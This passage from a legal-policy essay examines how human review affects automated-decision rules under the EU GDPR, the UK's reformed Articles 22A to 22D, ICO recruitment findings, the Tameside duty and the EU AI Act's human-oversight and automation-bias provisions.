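The AP found that there was no human reviewer, so this was a fairly easy case under Article 22. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided a harder case in April 2023, brought by drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that employees in a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. For instance, Uber had not shown what qualifications they had. The court therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated.

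The appeal ruling matters more for companies that already have a human in the loop. It supports the regulators' view that a nominal reviewer does not take a decision outside Article 22, a question that did not arise in SCHUFA. It also shows the importance of evidence. A driver cannot see how long an employee in another country spent on the file, but the company can record it. Uber lost because it could not back up its account of the review, not because it was proved that its reviewers never thought about the cases.

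EU law now has a more direct rule for platform workers. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

### What people lose when a human takes part

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing two loan applications. One employee confirms the first refusal without opening the file. Another spends five minutes on the second file, finds nothing to outweigh the recommendation and refuses the loan. The software may have influenced both decisions equally, but only the first was clearly based solely on automated processing.

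| | Solely automated refusal | Refusal after a meaningful human review |
|---|---|---|
| Does the bank need an exception under Article 22? | Yes | No |
| Can the applicant have a human intervene afterwards? | Yes | Not under Article 22 |
| Can the applicant contest the decision? | Yes | Not under Article 22 |
| Must the bank explain the software's logic? | Yes | Doubtful |
| Can the applicant get a copy of their data? | Yes | Yes |
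| Must the bank have a lawful basis for using the data? | Yes | Yes |

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. The safeguards exist to provide human review, and the second applicant has already had it. If Article 22 covered every decision that software influenced, a bank would need an exception whenever an employee used a spreadsheet to help make a decision. The threshold also gives companies a reason to employ reviewers who have real authority.

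But a review before the decision is a poor substitute for one afterwards, because a reviewer working through a queue usually sees only what is in the file. An applicant who can respond might explain that the missed payment belonged to someone with the same name, or send a document the software never had. Under the regulators' guidelines, a reviewer who intervenes after an automated decision should consider such new information. The second applicant in the example has no right under Article 22 to present it to anyone. Other parts of the GDPR still let them ask the bank to correct inaccurate data, but the bank does not then have to reconsider the loan.

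The Article 22 safeguards also stop applying once human review meets the threshold, however much the software contributed to the decision. The software may have shaped most of the result by choosing which documents the employee saw, putting "high risk" at the top of the page and setting refusal as the default. The safeguards still don't apply if the employee considers the file and has the authority and competence to decide otherwise. Five minutes of an employee's time may cost a company less than explaining the model and handling challenges to it, so Article 22 can give companies an incentive to add just enough human review to pass the test.

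Human work at an earlier stage, by contrast, hardly counts. If a bank's credit committee spent a month debating where to set the cut-off, and software then applied it to each applicant without human involvement, every refusal would still be solely automated. Chiodo and colleagues criticise the law for considering the human role only at the final step. This criticism is only partly fair to Article 22, because a committee that sets a general rule has not considered any one applicant, and individual treatment is part of what the article protects. The criticism is stronger where an employee helps to shape a particular applicant's assessment before the final step.

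SCHUFA closes part of the gap. If an outside agency's score largely determines the result, the applicant can invoke the safeguards against the agency, even if a conscientious bank employee signs the decision letter. The ruling gives less protection to people whose bank, employer or hospital runs its own software, at least until courts decide whether the same reasoning applies to them.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

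The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of a package on data rules, separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission wanted to replace the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a list of the conditions under which companies may make them. It also wanted companies to be able to rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

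The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In a separate paper, EDRi (2026) warned that the change to the contract exception would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. This second change would probably have more practical effect, because the 2018 guidelines treat automation as unnecessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. A bank that could afford loan officers would have trouble showing that automation was necessary.

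Member states' governments in the Council of the EU resisted the first change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. In April the country chairing the talks presented another compromise. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that this version kept the prohibition but loosened the contract exception through a recital, under which automation could be "necessary" even if it was not the only way to make the decision.

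Both versions would leave open the gap that a human reviewer creates, because they still cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The looser contract exception might lead more companies to remove human reviewers, but those that openly relied on it would have to let people contest the result and get a human to intervene. Some applicants might be better off with those rights than with an employee who looks only briefly at their file before the decision.

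The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks between the institutions can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl expects Parliament to have one in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the Council and Parliament agree on a text, the current Article 22 remains in force in the EU, while the UK has already replaced its version with looser rules for most decisions.

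## UK law on automated and AI-assisted decisions

On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles still separate decisions that a human helps to make from decisions that software makes alone, but they allow software to make far more decisions alone. For example, a bank no longer needs to rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22 to let software refuse a loan.

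### From prohibition to permission

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The EU text has no such definition. Anyone applying the UK test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. As in the EU, the rules cover only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect.

EU regulators had already read much the same test into the word "solely". The bigger change is for companies that make decisions without meaningful human involvement. They used to need an exception, but now they can generally make these decisions if they have a lawful basis for using the data and provide safeguards. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Companies cannot use "recognised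 legitimate interests" as their lawful basis. This basis covers a set of pre-approved public-interest purposes for which an organisation does not have to assess the effect on people.

Article 22C lists four safeguards. The company must give people information about significant automated decisions it has taken about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

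The article does not say that this human intervention must be meaningful. By contrast, the Act's parallel rules for the police let a force withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting a criminal investigation, but only if it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and with "meaningful human involvement". A court might well read the same standard into Article 22C, since a token review after a refusal would be of little use to the applicant.

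Article 22B sets stricter rules for significant decisions based even partly on special category data, such as health records, so a bank could not avoid them by using mostly financial data. Software may make such a decision if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind it. Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and the use of the special category data must also serve a substantial public interest. Providing the four safeguards would not be enough to let the hospital's software clear scans by itself.

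| | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Can software alone refuse a loan using ordinary data? | Only under an exception for contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent | Yes, with a lawful basis and the four safeguards |
| Can software alone make a significant decision using health data? | Only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest | Only with explicit consent, or if a contract or law provides for it and there is a substantial public interest |
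| Does the legislation define "solely"? | No | Yes, as no meaningful human involvement |
| Can a minister specify what counts as meaningful involvement? | No | Yes, with Parliament's approval |

Under Article 22D, the minister could make regulations that tighten or loosen the test. These could provide that a reviewer who sees only a score is not meaningfully involved, or that a particular kind of quick check is enough.

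Before the Act passed, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that the bill removed an existing right for all decisions that did not use special category data. Its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* also warned that Parliament might miss a chance to clarify the safeguards. The first objection is correct, though the old right had exceptions. A company used to need one of those exceptions before it automated a decision, but now the person affected has to challenge the result afterwards, and many people will not.

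Accounts that treat UK and EU law as identical are therefore out of date. Chiodo and colleagues' paper on human-in-the-loop setups treats them this way, which was reasonable while the UK still had its copy of Article 22. A UK credit agency using ordinary data would not need the involved interaction the paper recommends for SCHUFA, because it could keep the calculation fully automated if it provided the safeguards. UK courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because new CJEU judgments no longer bound them when it was issued.

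Even specialist guidance has been slow to reflect the new rules. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review from a London public-sector technology body and a law firm, still describes Article 22 as the UK rule and says the Act "will relax" it. Article 22 still governs decisions made before the new rules took effect, because those rules are not retroactive. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* calls these changes, together with looser rules on reusing data, the most material divergence from the EU GDPR since Brexit.

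The Act also sets a much lower threshold for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". Decisions would therefore fall outside that category if an officer could change every result but never looked at one. The same officer would probably not be enough under the general test in Article 22A, which depends on whether a human was actually involved.

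### The regulator's draft guidance

On 31 March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, with the same powers (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026).

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the scope section of the ICO's draft guidance, gives five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision while their review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also be trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should take into account the data and factors behind the decision. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

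The reviewer should meet these criteria in every person's case, so spot checks are not enough. If a bank's employee properly reviews one refusal in 20, the other 19 are still solely automated. The review must also come before the bank applies the decision. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as review, because neither gives a person control over the result in a particular case.

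This test is demanding, but it applies only if there is a "decision". Under the draft's narrow reading, a decision must involve some evaluation or analysis of personal information. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept and software enforces the rule, the ICO considers that a human made the decision. It takes the same view of yes-or-no questions at the start of a job application, such as whether the applicant has a required qualification.

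This is hard to reconcile with the point about designers, because building a scoring model in advance does not count as meaningful involvement in its results, while setting a simple rule in advance counts as making the decision. The distinction makes some sense, since a simple rule leaves the software nothing to evaluate. But if a lender automatically rejects anyone with a missed payment in the past year, and that counts as a simple rule, a rejected applicant has no right to human intervention under Article 22C, even if the record of the missed payment is wrong. The definition in Article 22A does not mention evaluation, so a court could disagree with the ICO about simple rules.

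The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May, but ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The draft clearly shows companies how the regulator interprets the law, but it may change and does not bind the courts.

### Token review in recruitment

The ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a study of automated recruitment, on the same day as the draft guidance. It draws on evidence from more than 30 employers who agreed to talk to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Pannone Corporate's *Making automated decisions during recruitment* puts the number at 37. The employers mostly used automated tools early in the process, to score material such as CVs, written answers, video interviews and behavioural games.

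The ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* finds that hiring software was in practice rejecting low-scoring candidates, because managers were often unlikely to look at these candidates' scores or answers. Most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose who went through.

One case study describes a tool that marks job candidates red, amber or green. The manager can read everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button and could have decided otherwise. On this reading, the successful candidate has had a human decision but the rejected red candidates have not, although they have more reason to want one.

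Chiodo and colleagues' view of a reviewer who follows a cut-off fits the ICO's approach better than the SCHUFA judgment. To know which rules apply, an employer has to find out how its managers handle cases marked red.

Cursory human review saves employers time. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 places. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 833 hours, or 22 weeks of full-time work for one person. Employers buy these tools to avoid that work, and the ICO found that the conflict between efficiency and human involvement was most noticeable when employers rejected applicants.

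Because many employers did not realise they were making automated decisions, they had not told candidates about them or set up the required safeguards. Many did have ordinary procedures for challenging a recruitment decision, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on.

The employers volunteered for the study and the ICO did not audit them, so the results can't show what share of all UK employers make this mistake. The ICO also did not examine what happened to candidates. The findings are still rather worrying, because employers who volunteer to talk to their regulator are probably more careful than average.

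They also cast doubt on organisations' self-reported figures. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 2% reported no oversight. In another survey, 1% of businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making, rising to 10% of large ones. The assessment infers that the true figure is low because many systems keep a human involved. But the recruitment employers also said they kept a human involved, and many of them did not do so for the people they rejected.

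The ICO says employers can either make sure that a human is meaningfully involved in each decision about each candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that the regulator wrote to 16 unnamed organisations that were probably making automated decisions, and that all of them committed to act on its recommendations. The ICO expects employers to test regularly for bias, tell candidates clearly when and how they use automation, and explain how to challenge a decision and ask for a human review.

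For an employer with 10,000 applications, the second option is likely to be much cheaper, because only some rejected candidates will ask for a review. It may also be better for candidates than having a manager glance at each application, provided they know they can ask. The new law therefore gives employers less reason to pretend that a human decided, though an employer that admits a decision was automated still takes on duties it would avoid if a human had meaningfully reviewed it.

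### AI agents and the planned code

The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Unlike with ordinary guidance, the ICO will take the code into account when it enforces the law. In May 2026 it said it would work on the code, and on separate guidance for AI agents, during 2026/27.

On 8 October the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as booking, buying and sharing data for someone. The 37-page document covers six themes, including transparency, accountability and automated decision-making, and sets out what the ICO already expects under each (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). It creates no new duties, but the responses will inform the code. On the same day, Richard Nevinson of the ICO said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures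 data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

Agents make the draft test harder to apply because they turn one decision into many steps. Suppose a recruiter tells an agent to find ten good candidates and approves its plan. The agent then searches CVs, scores 600 people and emails 590 rejections, without the recruiter considering any of the people rejected. On the draft's reasoning, approving the plan looks much like designing the system, so the rejections would be solely automated. The employer would have to provide the safeguards unless the agent held the emails until someone had reviewed each candidate.

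### When an official decides with AI advice

If a human takes a meaningful part in the decision, Article 22C doesn't apply, however much the software influenced the result. No general UK statute then requires the oversight to be effective. Even Article 22A doesn't quite require it. A bank with a careless reviewer breaks the law if it lacks the safeguards, but it can comply by adding them without making the reviewer more careful. LOTI and Shoosmiths note that wider data protection law and public-sector rules can still require human review and transparency in many cases. Public authorities are also subject to the common law.

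*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that a common law duty should extend to the AI tools officials rely on. The duty comes from a 1976 dispute between the education secretary and the council in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had planned to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives, but after an election the new council decided to keep them. The new council had little time to select pupils, and teachers were threatening not to help. The education secretary considered its decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

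The House of Lords ruled against the education secretary. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lawyers call the duty to take those steps the *Tameside* duty of inquiry. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

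Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation may know the facts of the case and the software's score without knowing whether the software is any good. Where AI materially influences a decision, Huq says, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the individual facts. How far the authority must go depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the tool. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where key input data came from or how good it is.

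In England, a homeless person who is vulnerable, for example because of mental illness, has priority for housing help. Suppose a council's software scores how vulnerable each applicant is, and an official refuses priority to someone with severe depression who scored 22 out of 100. The decision was not solely automated, because the official read the file.

A court applying Huq's argument might ask whether the score measured vulnerability in the legal sense. If the developer had trained the software on the council's past decisions, the score might only predict what the council usually decides, including its mistakes. The court might also ask whether anyone had tested the software on people with mental illness. An official could not answer either question by reading the applicant's file more carefully, and could hardly test the software alone, so the council would have to test it before giving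 it to staff.

This duty is limited. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a failed challenge over where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said that it is mainly for the authority to decide what inquiries to make. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the necessary information, not merely because more inquiries would have been sensible. The missing information must also be so central that the decision was irrational without it. A council that relied on the developer's own accuracy tests might therefore win, even if a careful council would have run its own.

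Huq reports that Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, thinks the duty should be more demanding than this standard when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that courts can keep the existing standard, because heavy reliance on a tool can make information about that tool central to a rational decision. Huq also cites *Balajigari* (2019), in which the Court of Appeal said that relevant information becomes more important as an authority's discretion widens.

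Huq's version would be easier for a judge to adopt because it needs no new legal test. But the two approaches could lead to different results for the council that relied on the developer's tests. Under the existing standard, the council needs to show only that a reasonable authority could have relied on those tests without inquiring further, whereas a court applying closer review might ask whether they were enough for a decision that could leave someone homeless. Courts may expect more inquiry when the stakes are high. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case suggesting that the Home Secretary has a more onerous duty of inquiry in some immigration detention decisions.

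The applicant would also have to know that the council had used the software. The Joint Committee on Human Rights notes that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. Central government departments must publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, but local councils need not. The departments' register listed more than 100 systems by November 2025. Even an applicant who wins will usually get a new decision rather than compensation, and the council may refuse again after making better inquiries.

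### Human review of face matches in *Bridges*

The Court of Appeal has considered whether human review excuses a public authority from checking its software. South Wales Police used live facial recognition to compare people in public places with a watchlist. If the software found a possible match, an officer compared the two images before deciding whether to approach the person. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of the technology and lost in the High Court in 2019.

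The Court of Appeal allowed his appeal in 2020. It held that the legal framework was insufficient because it left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, the court also found that the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient and that the force had not met the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work affects equality. The court did not consider the intrusion disproportionate.

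Human review was most relevant to the equality duty. The High Court was reassured that nobody was stopped unless an officer agreed with the match. The Court of Appeal held that this was not enough, because the duty concerns the process an authority follows, and the force had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The judges added that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying faces. The force still had to meet its duty even though the manufacturer had kept details of the software confidential.

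The court did not find that the software was biased, but its reasoning makes sense because an officer who checks matches one at a time will struggle to notice a pattern that appears only when groups are compared. Suppose the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 people in one group and four in 1,000 in another. If officers catch half of the false matches in each group, the rates fall to 0.5 and two in 1,000, and people in the second group are still four times as likely to be stopped by mistake.

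*Bridges* therefore gives Huq's argument some support, because the court required a public body to investigate the tool as well as employ someone to check its results. But the ruling on bias rested on the equality duty, which would not help the homeless applicant if the software were equally bad for everyone. The court also did not rule out facial recognition with human review. New Law Journal's *Courts tighten scrutiny of AI and public power* (2026) reports that the Divisional Court has since upheld police use of the technology, because clear safeguards and proportionality requirements governed it.

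Neither the *Tameside* duty nor the equality duty normally applies to a private bank or employer. If a bank refuses someone after a real but poorly informed human review, that person has to rely on general data protection law, discrimination law or the rules of the bank's sector.

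## What the EU AI Act requires of providers, deployers and overseers

Data protection law gives companies a reason to involve a human, because Article 22 doesn't apply to a decision that a person has meaningfully reviewed. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act makes human oversight compulsory, even if a person already makes the final decision. The provider must design a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must choose and prepare the overseer.

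The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties but did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26, which contain most of them.

### From the provider to the overseer

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a screen that hides the AI's score for a scan until the clinician has marked it. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of borderline scans.

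The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What the overseer must be able to do | How it might look in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems | The clinician knows which tumours the software tends to miss, and notices when scores suddenly drop |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny | The software warns that a low score can make people search a scan less carefully |
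| Interpret the output correctly | The clinician knows that a score of 5 does not mean a 5% chance of cancer |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The clinician recalls a patient whose scan scored 5 |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | The clinician switches the software off and the scans return to an ordinary queue |

Under Article 13, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's comparison, the system's instructions must give its accuracy, any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and the oversight measures. So if the company knows that its software misses one kind of tumour, the instructions should warn the hospital. A clinician who has read the warning can foresee the mistake, which could affect who deserves blame. But the company owes the instructions to the hospital, and the clinician may know only what the hospital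 passes on.

Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". "Support" is the hardest of these to define. It could include enough time to read each scan, but a hospital might argue that a telephone helpline is enough.

The hospital must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the software as instructed could create a serious risk, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the regulator. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which could help a patient whose missed tumour is found within that time. In the scan example, the second doctor finds the tumour after eight months, so the hospital might already have deleted the logs.

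The Act puts no oversight duties on the overseer personally. An employed clinician is not an "operator", so a regulator cannot fine them under the Act for missing a tumour. The Act covers what the provider and the hospital must give the clinician. Other law determines what happens if the clinician uses it badly.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) has a much more precise rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing the faces of people in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

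The Act does not specify whether "separately" allows the second reviewer to see the first one's answer, which affects how much the second review adds. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms half of all false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only a quarter of them. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, both will confirm half.

The system's logs must record who verified the results. They don't have to record how long each person looked at the match or how many matches that person had already checked that day. An investigator could therefore find out whom to blame more easily than they could tell whether that person had a fair chance of noticing the error.

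EU or national lawmakers can disapply the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The Act still prohibits police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of remote biometric identification, so at least one person must take part. As under Article 22, the word "solely" makes it hard to decide how much that person must do.

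### When the duties begin

The oversight duties apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules.

Older systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's rules for high-risk systems cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the EU's recitals, one unit on the market before that date is enough for the exemption to apply. If the company lawfully sells its scan software to a single hospital in July 2028, it can keep selling the same version to others after August. Deployers are exempt too, so those hospitals would not have to comply with Article 26 for that version.

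Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may help patients in public hospitals. For other systems, the exemption could discourage useful improvements. For example, redesigning the clinician's screen to reduce automation bias might count as a significant change, which would bring the whole system under the Act.

The amendment also lets the Commission limit how Article 14 and other design requirements apply to AI in products if the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify any such cases by August 2027. Medical device rules could therefore replace some of Article 14 before it applies to the scan software.

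A weaker duty already applies. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use it sensibly. Since July 2026 they need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing any individual's level.

### How human involvement can reduce duties

Annex III uses are normally high-risk, but Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The provider must show that the system is intended for one of four things:

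- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of something a human has already done;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The exemption applies only to Annex III, so it does not cover products such as the scan software. The 2026 amendment did not change these conditions.

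Suppose a school uses software to find marks that depart from a teacher's usual pattern, and the teacher then reconsiders them. The software might qualify because the teacher has already done the marking. If the software marked the exams itself, the teacher's approval of the results would not be enough for it to qualify.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a person's part in the process "has no effect on the classification", as quoted in the legal blog Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that a system's intended purpose determines its classification, and that human oversight is a condition of compliance. Hogan Lovells adds that human involvement can still matter when a provider tries to meet one of the four conditions, as it does for the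 teacher who marks first.

This approach closes part of the gap in data protection law. A bank whose employee carefully reviews every loan file may fall outside Article 22, but its credit-scoring software is still high-risk under the AI Act. Once the rules apply, the bank will have to tell applicants that it uses the system. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain significant decisions, even if a human made the final choice. It does not give them a right to a second human review.

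The guidelines are still a draft, and the European Commission states that they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

Providers assess for themselves whether their systems meet the conditions in Article 6(3). They must document their reasoning, show it to a regulator on request and register the system in an EU database. The amendment shortened the registration form, so providers no longer have to include a summary of their grounds. Someone rejected for a job could find out from the database which condition the provider relied on, but not why the provider thought it was met.

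The possibility of human intervention can also affect whether a use is added to Annex III, because the Commission must take into account how autonomously the systems act and whether a human can override them. An industry could argue that its systems belong outside the list because someone can always reject their recommendations, but that argument is weak if people rarely reject them.

Under Article 50(4), which has applied since August 2026, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The organisation is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The amendment changed the article's rules on codes of practice, but not this exemption.

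The Act does not require the review to be "meaningful". Suppose a news site publishes 200 AI-written articles a day about local politics, and one editor spends 20 seconds on each. On a literal reading, the site can omit the label. A court might expect more, but the text does not state such a requirement. Editorial responsibility is the better safeguard because it makes someone answerable for the article, and that can be the publisher instead of the individual editor. Article 14 does not make anyone similarly answerable for the results of a high-risk system.

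### What counts as effective oversight

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but does not distinguish between the setups that Chiodo and colleagues describe. The power to override an output comes closest to requiring a real query, because it lets the clinician change the result. But the provider must enable that power only "as appropriate and proportionate", and might argue that a stop button is enough for its system. The Act also doesn't specify whether the clinician should see the score before or after looking at the scan.

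The Act also sets no measure of how effective oversight is. Providers must declare how accurate their systems are, but not how well people detect errors while using them. The company could correctly report that its software finds 94% of tumours without testing how many a clinician finds with its help at the end of a long list. Article 9 requires providers to test systems for compliance with the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, against metrics they set in advance, so a regulator could demand a test of the oversight measures. But because the Act doesn't name a metric, a provider might test only whether clinicians can find the stop button, and not whether they notice the software's errors.

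Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a more useful definition. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an effective overseer needs four things:

- *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what to do about it;
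- *self-control*, the ability to choose an action and carry it out;
- *fitting intentions*, which include wanting to reduce the risk.

Articles 13, 14 and 26 cover an overseer's ability to intervene and understanding of the system fairly well, through override powers, instructions and training, but they do much less for self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises a fleet of autonomous vehicles and finds the job so dull that their mind inevitably wanders. That person could understand the vehicles perfectly and have a working stop button, yet still fail to use it. The "support" that Article 26 requires might include breaks or more varied work, but the Act doesn't specifically require either. Fitting intentions are harder to regulate, though a hospital that rewards clinicians only for speed makes them less likely.

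Sterz and colleagues also argue that meeting the first three conditions is enough for moral responsibility. If they are right, a clinician who meets all three can fairly be held responsible for a miss. The case for blaming the clinician is weaker if oversight fails because the clinician did not meet one of them.

### Automation bias and the split between provider and deployer

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 appears to be the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, although overseers are probably subject to others. During drafting, the European Parliament warned that a human in the loop could not correct AI in every case, and that people might trust AI more than their own judgement. The final recitals leave out this explicit warning.

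Their main objection is that the Act's division of responsibility does not match the causes of the bias. Only the provider has an express duty to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs when the deployer's staff use the system. Design can contribute to it, as can individual, motivational and organisational factors. In the scan case, the company decides how prominently to display the score. The hospital decides whether managers question people who often disagree with the software and how many scans the clinician must read, and an on-screen warning does not reduce that number.

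The Act partly solves this by allowing the provider to write measures for the deployer into the instructions, which Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow. If the company's instructions limited each clinician to 60 scans a day, a hospital that expected 120 would struggle to show that it had complied. But Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out these measures, so a hospital might dispute how far a provider can dictate staffing.

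Providers also have mixed incentives. A strict limit makes the software less attractive to hospitals that want to save time, so a provider may prefer not to set one, which leaves clinicians with no protection from overwork. Or it may set a limit that no hospital could realistically meet and point to it after an accident, which gives the provider a defence without making the work safer.

Enforcement is difficult too. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that proving automation bias often requires knowing what an unbiased person would have decided. A later scan may show that a clinician missed a tumour, but not whether automation bias was the cause. In recruitment, an employer may never learn whether a rejected candidate would have done the job well.

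Laux and Ruschemeier question whether requiring awareness of automation bias is enough, or whether the Act should regulate the risk of this bias directly. They propose that technical standards should refer to the latest research on the bias and on how people work with AI. The rules could then reflect new findings without an amendment to the Act. But providers would have to interpret research that Laux and Ruschemeier describe as complex and uncertain, so a standard would also need to give them practical tests.

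### Flexible wording and the missing standard

It makes sense for Article 14 to be flexible, because no single oversight setup would suit every high-risk system. The high-risk examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include exam scoring, CV-sorting software and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. A teacher can correct an exam mark a week later, while a surgeon may need to take control immediately.

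EU lawmakers expected the detail to come from harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a standard whose reference the EU has published, regulators presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The draft standard on oversight is prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 it was still a confidential working draft and had not reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC aimed to complete the delayed drafts in the last quarter of 2026. To save time, they decided to let six of the most delayed drafts go straight to publication after a positive vote at the enquiry stage.

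Even a detailed standard may not solve the whole problem, because it covers Articles 12 to 14, which concern the system and the provider's instructions. It could specify when the screen should reveal a score, but it is less suited to setting how many clinicians a hospital should employ. The 2026 amendment may help, because it requires the Commission to explain Article 26 in guidelines as well. Those guidelines could describe what "support" means, although they would not bind a court.

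### Protection for the overseer

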